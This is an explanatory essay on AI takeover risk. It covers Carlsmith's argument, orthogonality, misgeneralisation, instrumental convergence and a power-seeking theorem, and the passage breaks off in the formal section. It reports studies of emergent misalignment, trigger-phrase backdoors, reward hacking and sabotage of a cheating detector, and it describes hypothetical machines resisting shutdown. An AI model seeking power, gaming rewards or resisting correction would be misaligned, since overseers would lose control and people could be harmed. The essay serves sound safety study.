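# Could advanced automated systems come to dominate humanity?

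## What would it mean for machines to dominate humanity?

Machine domination of humanity is a hypothetical situation in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems, rather than people, hold lasting power over how human beings live and what becomes of them. In a related scenario, only a very few people hold that power. Writers have discussed such possibilities since the 1860s, at first half in jest. Mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have taken them seriously since about 1950.

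The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a *superintelligence* as a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In an *AI takeover*, AI systems gain control over human affairs without people's agreement, either suddenly or gradually. *Disempowerment* is people's loss of effective influence over the decisions that shape their future, which can happen even if they remain alive, healthy and rich.

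*Misalignment* means that a system has, or acts on, goals that its designers did not intend or that people would not endorse. A system is not misaligned just because it performs badly. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives the example of a system built to make money on the stock market. If it misjudges a share price and loses money, its designer did not intend the loss, but the system was still pursuing the right goal. A misaligned system is more like an employee who steals from the company than one who gives a poor presentation. Misalignment also comes in degrees. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), David Thorstad imagines a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. It is misaligned by most definitions, but it is not a cause for worry.

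### Four outcomes

"Domination" can refer to at least four different outcomes, and a good argument for one may be a poor argument for another.

Predicting extinction, the death of every human being, requires the most argument. Fiction can depict it without explaining how it would happen, as in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), where robots kill all but one person. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a financial collapse, a regional war or even an unprecedented global disaster would not by itself kill everybody, because people are scattered and live in very different circumstances, and some would adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. The paper also distinguishes extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation, after which people survive but cannot rebuild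 a viable future.

People might instead survive under machine control, as in Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947). Its machines are directed to serve people and guard them from harm, and they do so by interfering in every part of life and lobotomising those who resist. A milder version, in which the machines are considerate and most people are content, would still be an AI takeover if nobody had agreed to it.

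Humans could lose influence gradually, without machines seizing power at any particular moment. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a sequence in which people transfer important decisions to AI systems, gradually lose their own ability to make those decisions, and finally have no realistic way to take them back. The disempowerment becomes permanent only at that last stage. A society that delegates many decisions but keeps the right to overrule its machines, and the practical ability to replace them, has not reached it.

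Domination could also mean rule by a few people who control the machines. The systems may do exactly what their owners want. Past rulers depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse an order, but a ruler with automated soldiers and officials would not have to rely on such people. Everyone outside the ruling group would lose power, even though the machines themselves had not taken control.

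These outcomes can also follow one another. A population that depended on machines would find it hard to resist a takeover, and a small ruling group might lose control of the systems that keep it in power.

### The idea from 1863 to 2014

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter by the future novelist Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius" and reprinted in his *Canterbury Pieces*. Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life, in which usefulness to people takes the place of the natural selection that acts on plants and animals. "We are ourselves creating our own successors," he wrote. He predicted that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would live comfortably because the machines would need people to look after them. He thought people were losing control day by day, as more of them spent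 their working lives tending machinery, and he did not expect a revolt. He proposed destroying every machine immediately, and added that if this was impossible, people's servitude had already begun.

Two years later, in the same newspaper, Butler took the other side. He wrote that it was a mistake to treat machines as separate creatures that might triumph over mankind, and that each invention added a limb to the human body. People still disagree about whether an AI system is a tool, and so an extension of whoever uses it, or something closer to a rival.

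Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early arguments, traces the idea from satire into science. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, argued in 1951 that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". He said we should expect them to take control at some stage, and referred his audience to Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded the study of control and communication in animals and machines, described how Butler's prediction could come true. His *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) discussed a draughts program that adjusted its strategy using the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of training and play, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener used this example to answer a common objection to Butler, that nothing can come out of a machine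 that its makers did not put in. He worried most that a machine could finish its work before anyone understood what it was doing, even if people could in principle correct it. For example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it. Wiener concluded that if people cannot intervene in time, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they want. He also argued that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", so the wish for a perfect mechanical servant is contradictory.

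In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1964), the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones. People would then need to invent nothing further, provided the first machine was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it. Good opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, and only later allows that the human race might become redundant.

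By 1970 Good had grown warier of easy remedies. Some people proposed that humans keep control of the power switch. Good replied, in a passage Muehlhauser reproduces, that the machine could recommend who should operate it, recommend that they be well paid, and later replace them with robots. Cade, another writer in Muehlhauser's timeline, argued in 1966 that governments would themselves hand control to machines, because any nation that refused would be dominated by nations that had already done so.

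In his 2014 book on superintelligence, Bostrom developed these scattered remarks into a systematic case. He argued that humans owe their dominant position on the planet to a modest advantage in general intelligence, and that if machines surpassed them, humanity's fate would depend on what the machines did.

### The gorilla problem

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave this last idea its best-known name, the gorilla problem, in a 2019 book. Campanella (2024) writes in *Which AI Risks Matter?* that around ten million years ago the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise, by chance, to the lineage that led to humans. The two species still share almost 98 per cent of their genes, yet whether gorillas survive now depends mostly on human decisions. According to The Next Web, Russell asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains machines substantially more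 intelligent than they are.

Carlsmith discusses the same comparison with chimpanzees instead of gorillas and finds it suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. It is also unclear whether intelligence explains human power. A single person without education or tools would probably fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so much of the human advantage seems to come from culture and accumulated technology. The most important difference is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people choose how to build AI systems and what to connect them to.

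That last point weakens the analogy considerably, but it is reassuring only if people steer the technology well. The comparison still shows that a species can lose control of its future to a more capable one that bears it no ill will. Whether this would happen with machines depends on what goals the machines have and what they can do.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's report breaks the worry into separate claims about systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking, military strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives; and they understand the world well enough to see what gaining power over people would achieve. The Go-playing program AlphaGo makes plans but lacks the third property, because it models only the game. The argument does not require the systems to be superintelligent.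 Carlsmith uses *power* to mean roughly whatever helps many different agents to reach many different objectives. The argument is set out below, with Thorstad's labels for its steps.

1. Possibility: by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties.
2. Incentives: people have strong reasons to build and use them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build such systems so that they would never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
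4. Power-seeking: some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, with very large effects. Carlsmith suggests more than a trillion dollars of damage in total.
5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe: this outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

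Carlsmith makes each of the six steps conditional on the ones before it, so the probability of the conclusion is the product of their probabilities. If every step had an 80 per cent chance, the conclusion would have about a 26 per cent chance. A critic can therefore undermine the argument by refuting one step or by casting doubt on several.

The claim that people will have incentives to build systems that plan is less obvious than it looks. Translating text and classifying proteins, two of Carlsmith's examples, do not seem to require a system that plans with a broad picture of the world. He adds that people have often been wrong to assume that a machine will need some ability because humans use it for the same task. But running a business or a programme of experiments does seem to require planning. Planning systems may also be the cheapest kind to build, or planning may emerge unintentionally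 in any sufficiently sophisticated system. Dividing the work among several programs offers only limited protection. One program might propose business strategies, another predict their earnings and a third check their legality. None of them would pursue the company's goals alone, but the combination would still behave as a planner.

The fourth step separates this argument from ordinary fears about technology. A capable system seeking power would work against the people trying to correct it, whereas radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but does not work against the people doing so. Carlsmith thinks misaligned systems that don't seek power could do much harm, but that people would probably notice and correct them in time.

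In the final step, Carlsmith objects to AI systems forcing people to share power before people understand what is at stake. He does not claim that people have a deep right to rule over the machines they build, and sharing power with AI systems might even prove to be the right course. Thorstad notes that some philosophers reject this step altogether, for example because they think wiser and more numerous successors might replace humanity without making the world worse.

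The slower routes to domination do not require the middle steps of the chain, in which systems are misaligned and seek power. If people hand over decisions because machines make them better or more cheaply, the argument requires capable systems, strong incentives, and a reason why people could not take the decisions back. The last step also becomes harder to judge, because Carlsmith is concerned with disempowerment that nobody intended, and here people would have chosen every small step without choosing the result.

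Rule by a few does not require alignment to be difficult either. It may be more likely if alignment is not difficult, because an aspiring ruler would want systems that reliably do what their owners intend. A complete technical solution to misalignment would block the route that Carlsmith describes but not this one.

### How current systems learn and act

Developers build the leading AI systems of 2026 around neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a vast number of adjustable values. In the first stage of training, the network predicts the next fragment of a text, and a training program adjusts the values to make the correct fragment more probable. Over an enormous quantity of books, web pages and computer code, the network learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. In the next stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as answering a question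 or repairing a program, and human raters, other models or automatic checks score the attempts. The training program then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Good expected something similar in 1964, when he described artificial neural circuitry that would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. Developers choose the texts and the scoring but do not write the system's goals directly, so whatever goals the system has result from training.

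A model becomes an *agent* when developers connect it to tools. The model writes a command, other software runs it and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. This cycle repeats many times. By late 2026 such agents, alone or in large teams, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. People still set the tasks, own the computers and can stop the work, though they often do not read every step. In 2021 Carlsmith judged that existing systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. Today's systems can at least plan. Carlsmith also observed that training a system on huge quantities of internet text is a poor way to keep it ignorant of its own situation, and developers still train systems this way.

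## Why might a superintelligent system lack human values?

Developers cannot read a system's goals in its code and check that they match what was intended, because the goals result from training. A superintelligent system could still have good goals. Any sufficiently intelligent machine might come to care about people, or developers might instil good goals through training. Those who expect misaligned superintelligence reply that intelligence does not guarantee good goals and that training is unreliable.

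### Intelligence and final goals

The *orthogonality thesis*, which Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else.

Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A search for effective plans can serve any purpose, just as a route-finding program works equally well for an ambulance and a getaway car. A superintelligence could therefore have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on a particular island, or of making as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom thinks such goals strike people as stupid because people generalise from a narrow sample of minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different, but their brains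 were nearly identical, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *The Value Loading Problem* (2015) that a mind can be highly intelligent without sharing human values. Suppose a mind compares a civilisation of happy and varied beings with a universe full of paperclips, and some step in its workings ranks the civilisation higher. We can imagine another mind, with the same knowledge and skill at planning, in which that step ranks the paperclips higher. The second mind need not be mistaken about any fact. Yudkowsky traces the idea to David Hume, who observed in 1739 that writers slide from statements about what is the case to claims about what ought to be.

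Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis concerns what is possible and does not show that bad goals are likely. Bostrom notes that designers might succeed in choosing a system's goals, or that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit human ones. *Arguing orthogonality, published form* defends a narrower thesis that is closer to engineering. It argues that superintelligent agents with arbitrary goals could exist, that people who can build human-level systems could give them a very broad range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligence people build directly or indirectly. This narrower thesis still does not establish which goals a real project would produce.

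### Would a superintelligence discover what is right?

If moral truths exist, a superintelligence might find them and act on them. The philosopher Leonard Dung examines two versions of this idea in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024).

According to the simpler version, moral reasoning is part of reasoning in general. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon point out that people can ask whether their goals are sensible, so a system that surpasses people in every domain should be able to ask this too, and should see that making paperclips is not worth sacrificing a universe. Peter Railton adds evidence from psychopaths, whose moral failings accompany other cognitive deficits. He suggests that learning to respond to a situation's ethical features and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. Dung also cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation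 that very few of the great twentieth-century scientists supported Nazi Germany.

Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, not from moral understanding. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world without being motivated to act on them. If its only final goal is to make paperclips, it can reconsider that goal, but it will judge any proposed change by whether it would lead to more paperclips, so it will normally have no motive to make the change.

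People sometimes change their deepest aims after reflection, which seems to count against this view. Dung suggests that an AI system's goals may be better compared to human drives such as the need for food and air, which nobody reasons themselves out of. He also thinks that training may fix an AI system's goals independently of its reasoning, even if human goals develop differently. His reply works well against Müller and Cannon, but less well against Railton, who does not claim that an immoral superintelligence is impossible. If systems normally acquire some concern for people while learning to reason about them, an indifferent superintelligence could be possible but rare.

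The mathematician Olle Häggström constructed the more elaborate version from three philosophical positions. The first is *moral realism*, the view that there are objective moral truths. The second is that these truths are knowable. The third is the strong form of *moral internalism*, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. If all three are correct, a superintelligence would know the moral truths, and it seems to follow that it would be motivated to act morally.

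These positions are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 per cent towards internalism. But Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so fewer people will hold both views than those figures suggest.

Dung also argues that the conclusion does not follow even if all three positions are true. Philosophers have long discussed the *amoralist*, a person who can explain why cruelty is wrong but feels no reluctance to be cruel. Strong internalists accept that such a person could exist but deny that the person sincerely judges cruelty to be wrong, because on their view a judgement without motivation does not count as a moral judgement. So if a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, internalists will conclude that it was not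 making a genuine moral judgement, which Dung remarks is not comforting.

*The domain of orthogonality* argues that if moral truths motivate whoever grasps them, they would rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph of possible combinations of intelligence and goals. Bostrom answers that a system might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp such truths fully. That is possible, but a system that surpassed people in virtually all domains would then have an odd gap in its understanding.

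A machine might treat people well because it benefits from doing so, because it has acquired a lasting benevolent disposition, or because it values human welfare for its own sake. Fox and Shulman, in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (2010), conclude that each of these is either insufficient or unlikely to arise without deliberate design. Self-interest is an especially weak safeguard because it protects people only while they have something the machine needs.

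Dung thinks a successful attack on the orthogonality thesis would have to show that a system cannot learn certain abilities without having certain goals. Reinforcement learning gives some evidence that abilities do not depend on goals in this way. Programmers can train a sophisticated network to pursue a video-game score, and if the scoring rule contains a loophole, the system may become superhumanly good at something pointless, such as moving in circles to collect rewards. But a video game is a limited environment, and Dung leaves open whether many different reward rules could also produce the ability to solve a wide range of real-world problems.

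### The complexity of human values

If a system does not acquire good goals by becoming intelligent, its developers must supply them. Yudkowsky argues in *Complexity of value* that this is hard because human values have high *algorithmic complexity*, meaning that even the shortest computer program that specified them would be long. He starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, which includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, fairness, freedom, adventure and many others.

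A system given only one human value, such as happiness, would not necessarily preserve the rest. Giving people slightly more freedom often makes them slightly happier, so a weak system that pursued only happiness might support freedom. A powerful one would look for whatever produced the most happiness, and might settle on a vast number of brains fixed at maximum pleasure. Yudkowsky imagines programmers trying to correct such a system. When they rule out wires in the pleasure centre, it offers a pleasant simulation. When they explain that relationships should be real, they must also specify what makes a relationship good. Each correction requires facts about human preferences that the earlier ones did not contain.

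He adds that value is *fragile*. Suppose an exact description of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes of data. A system with 950 of them might achieve none of the value, rather than 95 per cent of it, if the missing bytes specified that somebody must be conscious to enjoy the result.

Yudkowsky argues that a few simple principles of reasoning apply to all questions of fact, which is why brains that natural selection shaped to find fruit trees and avoid poisonous snakes could later work out the motions of the planets. He thinks no such principles underlie morality, so a system that has learned to behave well in many familiar situations may behave badly in an unfamiliar one while remaining competent.

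In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace disputes the claim that human values are fragile. She points out that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Yet a neural network trained on many photographs almost never leaves out the nose, as a child drawing from memory might. Grace thinks leaving out a whole value is likewise the mistake of someone writing down human values from memory, and that a system that learns from examples would make smaller errors. Small errors might be tolerable, since people's values differ and each of us already lives with the prospect that others will shape the future.

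Grace's reply greatly weakens the argument from complexity. Yudkowsky's thesis concerns a system that must be complete when its makers finish it, with no further data from people, and nobody builds language models that way. A network that can learn from a library's worth of text can also learn a long specification. But Grace acknowledges a danger that more data would not remove. Training might produce a system that understands what its trainers want and pretends to want the same, while its own goals are entirely different.

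### Two ways in which training can fail

A *mis-specified reward* is one that does not match what the designers want. They usually cannot measure what they care about, so they reward something measurable that tends to accompany it. At first, raising the score also advances the designers' aim, but a system that explores enough strategies may find one that raises only the score.

Thorstad reports that researchers rewarded a simulated agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and that it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. He also quotes Russell's hypothetical case, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read the medical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because testing the compounds on everyone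 is the fastest way to find a cure. The people had asked only for a fast cure and left out everything else they wanted.

*Goal misgeneralisation* can occur even if the reward is exactly right, because different goals may produce the rewarded behaviour during training. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, an agent had to open chests using keys. Keys were scarce in training, so an agent with the goal of collecting keys would have acted much like one with the goal of opening chests. When the researchers put the agent where keys were plentiful, it collected them and neglected the chests. Another agent, trained to harvest timber where trees were abundant, learned to chop as fast as it could and destroyed the forest in a new setting.

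In a 2015 example, Yudkowsky describes a system that learns its goal from pictures of happy, smiling people. While the system is weak, it makes people smile, and its designers conclude that the method works. Later it becomes able to build things molecule by molecule and, following a goal that fitted every example it had seen, fills the universe with tiny smiling faces.

Designers can sometimes find a mis-specified reward by looking for unwanted behaviour that scores highly. Misgeneralisation is harder to catch because the system's behaviour looks right in training. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that developers reward a system for what it does and largely do not know why it does it. Testing in new situations helps, but leading systems can now often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour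 in response.

Everyone in this debate accepts that such failures happen, but Thorstad objects that they are too mild to show that a system would disempower humanity. An agent that hoards keys is much less misaligned than one that would do that. He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough. A system might give far too little weight to some forms of human disempowerment, or it might value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the loss. He argues that no known example of misgeneralisation comes close to either, and that many examples depend on very simple systems. He also expects broader training to narrow the range of errors, as it does in people.

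### The analogy with contraception

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that serious misalignment is the normal result of training. Their main evidence is natural selection, the one process known to have produced general intelligence. It favoured people only for passing on their genes, yet hardly anyone wants to have as many descendants as possible. People want sex, affection and sweet food, which led to surviving children in their ancestors' environment. Once people were clever enough to invent contraception, many chose to have sex without having children. Yudkowsky had made the same point in an earlier essay on Read the Sequences, where he noted that the brain provides pleasure from sex whether or not it is likely to lead to reproduction.

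In this argument, a process that selects for one result produces minds that want other things, which used to lead to that result. Those minds later gain the power to pursue those things without producing that result. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to do the same. According to Lawfare's review of their book, they also argue that training an AI to succeed trains it to want things, since a chess program that plays to win will reliably protect its queen. The review repeats their comparison with ice cream and Doritos, which people enjoy although neither existed when human appetites evolved. A superintelligence might similarly prefer something strange that it invented to anything its developers had in mind.

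Evolution serves here as a comparison for training. Whether selection would act on AI systems themselves is a separate question.

Critics object that natural selection had no designer. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to dog breeding. Breeders chose which wolves and dogs reproduced and what surroundings they lived in, and most modern breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. AI developers likewise choose the training texts, tasks and rewards. They also have better tools than breeders. A breeder must wait for a useful mutation, whereas gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how a slight change to each of a network's adjustable values would affect its score, then changes them all accordingly.

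Evolution also could not simply make people desire genetic success, because a genome contains no concept of it and people took thousands of years to form one. Developers may not share this handicap, since language models do have concepts such as human welfare, and training can connect them to behaviour. For example, developers have taught models to recognise a user's irrational beliefs and correct them gently. However, according to the essay, this sometimes goes wrong because developers also train models to please users, and a model may flatter a delusion instead. The essay also gives the example of a superintelligent dog that is fond of people but might still replace them with more devoted owners.

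Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training differs from evolution, but they think the differences make matters worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to the book, they point out that natural selection had to fit the design of a human into about 750 megabytes of DNA, which left no room for a complete guide to when lying is safe. Making people care about honesty and friendship was a compact way to make them look like good companions. Gradient descent adjusts every part of a network directly and can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it has less need of such shortcuts. A model can learn to predict what a loyal friend would write without becoming loyal, just as it can predict what a drunk person would say without being drunk.

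Both sides therefore appeal to the same fact, that gradient descent shapes a network in very fine detail. The critics infer that developers can remove bad behaviour precisely, while Yudkowsky and Soares infer that developers may get an imitation of good behaviour with something else beneath it. The analogy with evolution cannot settle which is right. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* complains that the book barely justifies its central claim that serious misalignment would result however people trained the system. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that such broad comparisons may have been useful in 2005, but that direct evidence about how trained AI systems behave in new situations now outweighs them. This seems correct as a matter of method. Evolution shows that a process can select for one thing and produce minds that want another, but experiments are needed to show how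 often AI training does this.

### Do language models already understand what people want?

Russell's cancer case is less plausible for a system that knows people object to tumours. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that agents built around language models are less dangerous than older kinds of AI because people can give them goals in ordinary language, and the agents understand enough about morality and human intentions to avoid absurd interpretations.

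Thorstad agrees, and tried Russell's case on GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, which he calls far from the best available. He asked it to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused, saying its purpose was to save lives and reduce suffering. It also rejected the idea of collecting keys and leaving the chests closed. Thorstad concludes that we should not assume a superintelligence would need its goals in a crude formula, since present systems already work without one.

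This is a good answer to the worry that a machine could ruin the world by taking an instruction literally, but it does not address Dung's point about the amoralist. A model that gives the right reasons for refusing shows only that it can produce those reasons, which a system with quite different goals could also do. Yudkowsky even thinks developers should be suspicious if an AI system seems to get moral questions right without effort, because telling programmers what they want to hear would be useful to almost any system that wanted their trust.

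That suspicion turns good answers into evidence of bad motives and leaves no way to show that a well-behaved model has good ones. A model's behavior when it has tools and a reward to gain is more informative than its answers in conversation. Models usually act on the ordinary meaning of a request, but Rendall and colleagues cite evidence of systems that knowingly broke rules in pursuit of reward, which cannot be explained by a failure to understand the rules.

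### Emergent misalignment

Experiments since 2025 have tested how firmly training ties a model's good behaviour to its understanding. In the original experiment, described in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless, and trained it further on 6,000 examples of code. In each example, a user asked for help with a program, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw.

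The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time. Some recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others offered dangerous advice to a user who was just bored. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. This effect, in which narrow training makes a model behave worse on unrelated subjects, is called *emergent misalignment*.

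Betley and colleagues ran comparisons to find the cause. Training on secure code did not have the effect. Training on the same flawed code did not have it either when the user had asked for the code for a computer security class, so the assistant was no longer deceiving anyone. In another version, the assistant wrote flawed code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model seemed normal until someone used the phrase, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the problem.

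Other groups soon found the effect in other settings. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. The models then gave misaligned answers to general questions up to 40 per cent of the time. The effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion adjustable values, which is tiny by current standards. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI examined affected models and found a pattern of internal activity that grew stronger as the models became misaligned. The pattern was associated with villainous characters in the original training text. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

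These findings count against relying on moral understanding alone. Training on a few thousand examples of insecure code changed what a model did with its knowledge of right and wrong. The examples contain no arguments about ethics, and it is hard to see how they could have made the model forget that knowledge. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* observes that people do not usually change character so wildly after a few recent rewards, and cites this as a reason to study AI systems directly instead of arguing from dogs or humans.

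Yet the results do not fit the picture of alien goals very well either, because the affected models behaved like recognisable human villains. They seem to have learned some general distinction between good and bad conduct, so that training them towards one kind of bad conduct also produced other kinds. If so, morality, at least as these networks represent it, may have more of a common core than Yudkowsky supposed, and training in one kind of good conduct might also encourage others. The quick recovery in OpenAI's experiments is consistent with that.

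The original experiments used examples that researchers had deliberately made harmful, which a careful developer would not use. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to ordinary practice in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. It learned to cheat, and its behaviour worsened in other ways at about the same time. When asked to work on a program for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the program in 12 per cent of trials. The researchers could prevent most of the wider misbehaviour, including sabotage, by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, though it still cheated. Developers can give that instruction only if they suspect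 that their tasks reward cheating.

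## Would a system without human values seek power over people?

A system with strange goals might only waste electricity. It would threaten humanity only if it also had a reason to take control away from people. The usual argument is that almost any goal provides such a reason, because a system can achieve more if it keeps running and has more resources, while people can switch it off and want the resources for themselves. If this is right, giving a system a harmless-sounding goal does not make it safe.

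### Instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. He expected goal-seeking systems to try to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He allowed for a few exceptional systems that would want to change their own goals.

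Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, makes a brief case for self-protection using a robot that plays chess. If its goal is to play good chess, and it plays no chess while it is off, then it should try to stay on, even if nobody has given it a fear of death.

Bostrom gave the idea its present name, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, in the same 2012 paper that set out the orthogonality thesis. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues as a means to something else. Instrumental convergence is the claim that a few such goals would improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's candidates are survival, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Later writers often group these as forms of power.

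Nick Bostrom's best-known illustration, from 2003, is a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine places no value on survival itself, but it expects fewer paperclips if someone destroys it or its programmers change its goal, so it has a reason to stop them. Energy, factories and better plans would all mean more paperclips. People matter to it because they might interfere and because they consist of useful matter. As Eliezer Yudkowsky put it, "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". A machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of π would have the same reasons, since another computer would always help.

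Both examples involve goals that are never finished. By contrast, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), describes an agent that wants only to bring somebody a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. It has no use for advanced technology or anyone's atoms, because acquiring them would delay the delivery.

### From useful to catastrophic

The paperclip story moves quickly from what would help the machine to what the machine would do. Thorstad separates three claims:

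1. Power would help: certain things, such as survival and resources, would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. Agents would pursue it: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to seek those things.
3. They would pursue it catastrophically: a wide range of agents would be likely to seek those things to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

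A system without human values might not seek power, even though power would plausibly help it. People do not pursue everything that would help them. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but is not at all likely to try to make it, because he values his time more and would probably fail. What an agent does depends on the sacrifices, the risks and the alternatives.

Some people reply that the costs would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so the reply assumes something about the agent's desires, which the orthogonality thesis gives us reason to avoid. This answer seems only partly right. Costs do depend on desires, but greater ability usually makes failure less likely and success quicker, whatever the agent wants.

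Thorstad says he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. He could use the money, but he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state may seek power without destroying all its competitors, since it may place at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

These comparisons show that wanting power does not imply wanting all of it. But the philosopher and the state are restrained by some concern for others, and a badly misaligned system might have none. A system that cared about people even modestly, and could get most of what it wanted without harming them, might well leave them alone, but the paperclip machine would not. Whether agents would seek power catastrophically therefore depends on how badly training goes wrong, which we cannot infer from instrumental convergence.

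### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a proof in place of the stories. The proof uses a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. At each step, the world is in one of a finite number of states. The agent chooses an action, which determines the next state or the probabilities of several possible next states. A reward function R gives each state s a number R(s). A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

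The agent may give less weight to later rewards. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1. The optimal value V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward that any policy can collect starting from state s, and an optimal policy collects that total.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They consider many possible reward functions, work out how well the agent could do from a given state under each, and take the average:

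POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot affect that reward. The fraction in front turns a total into an average per step, so the result does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

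The theorem concerns what is best under "most" reward functions, and this word has a special meaning. Take any reward function and rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way. One action is better than another for most reward functions if, whichever function we started with, at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second:

number of rearrangements where a beats b ≥ number where b beats a

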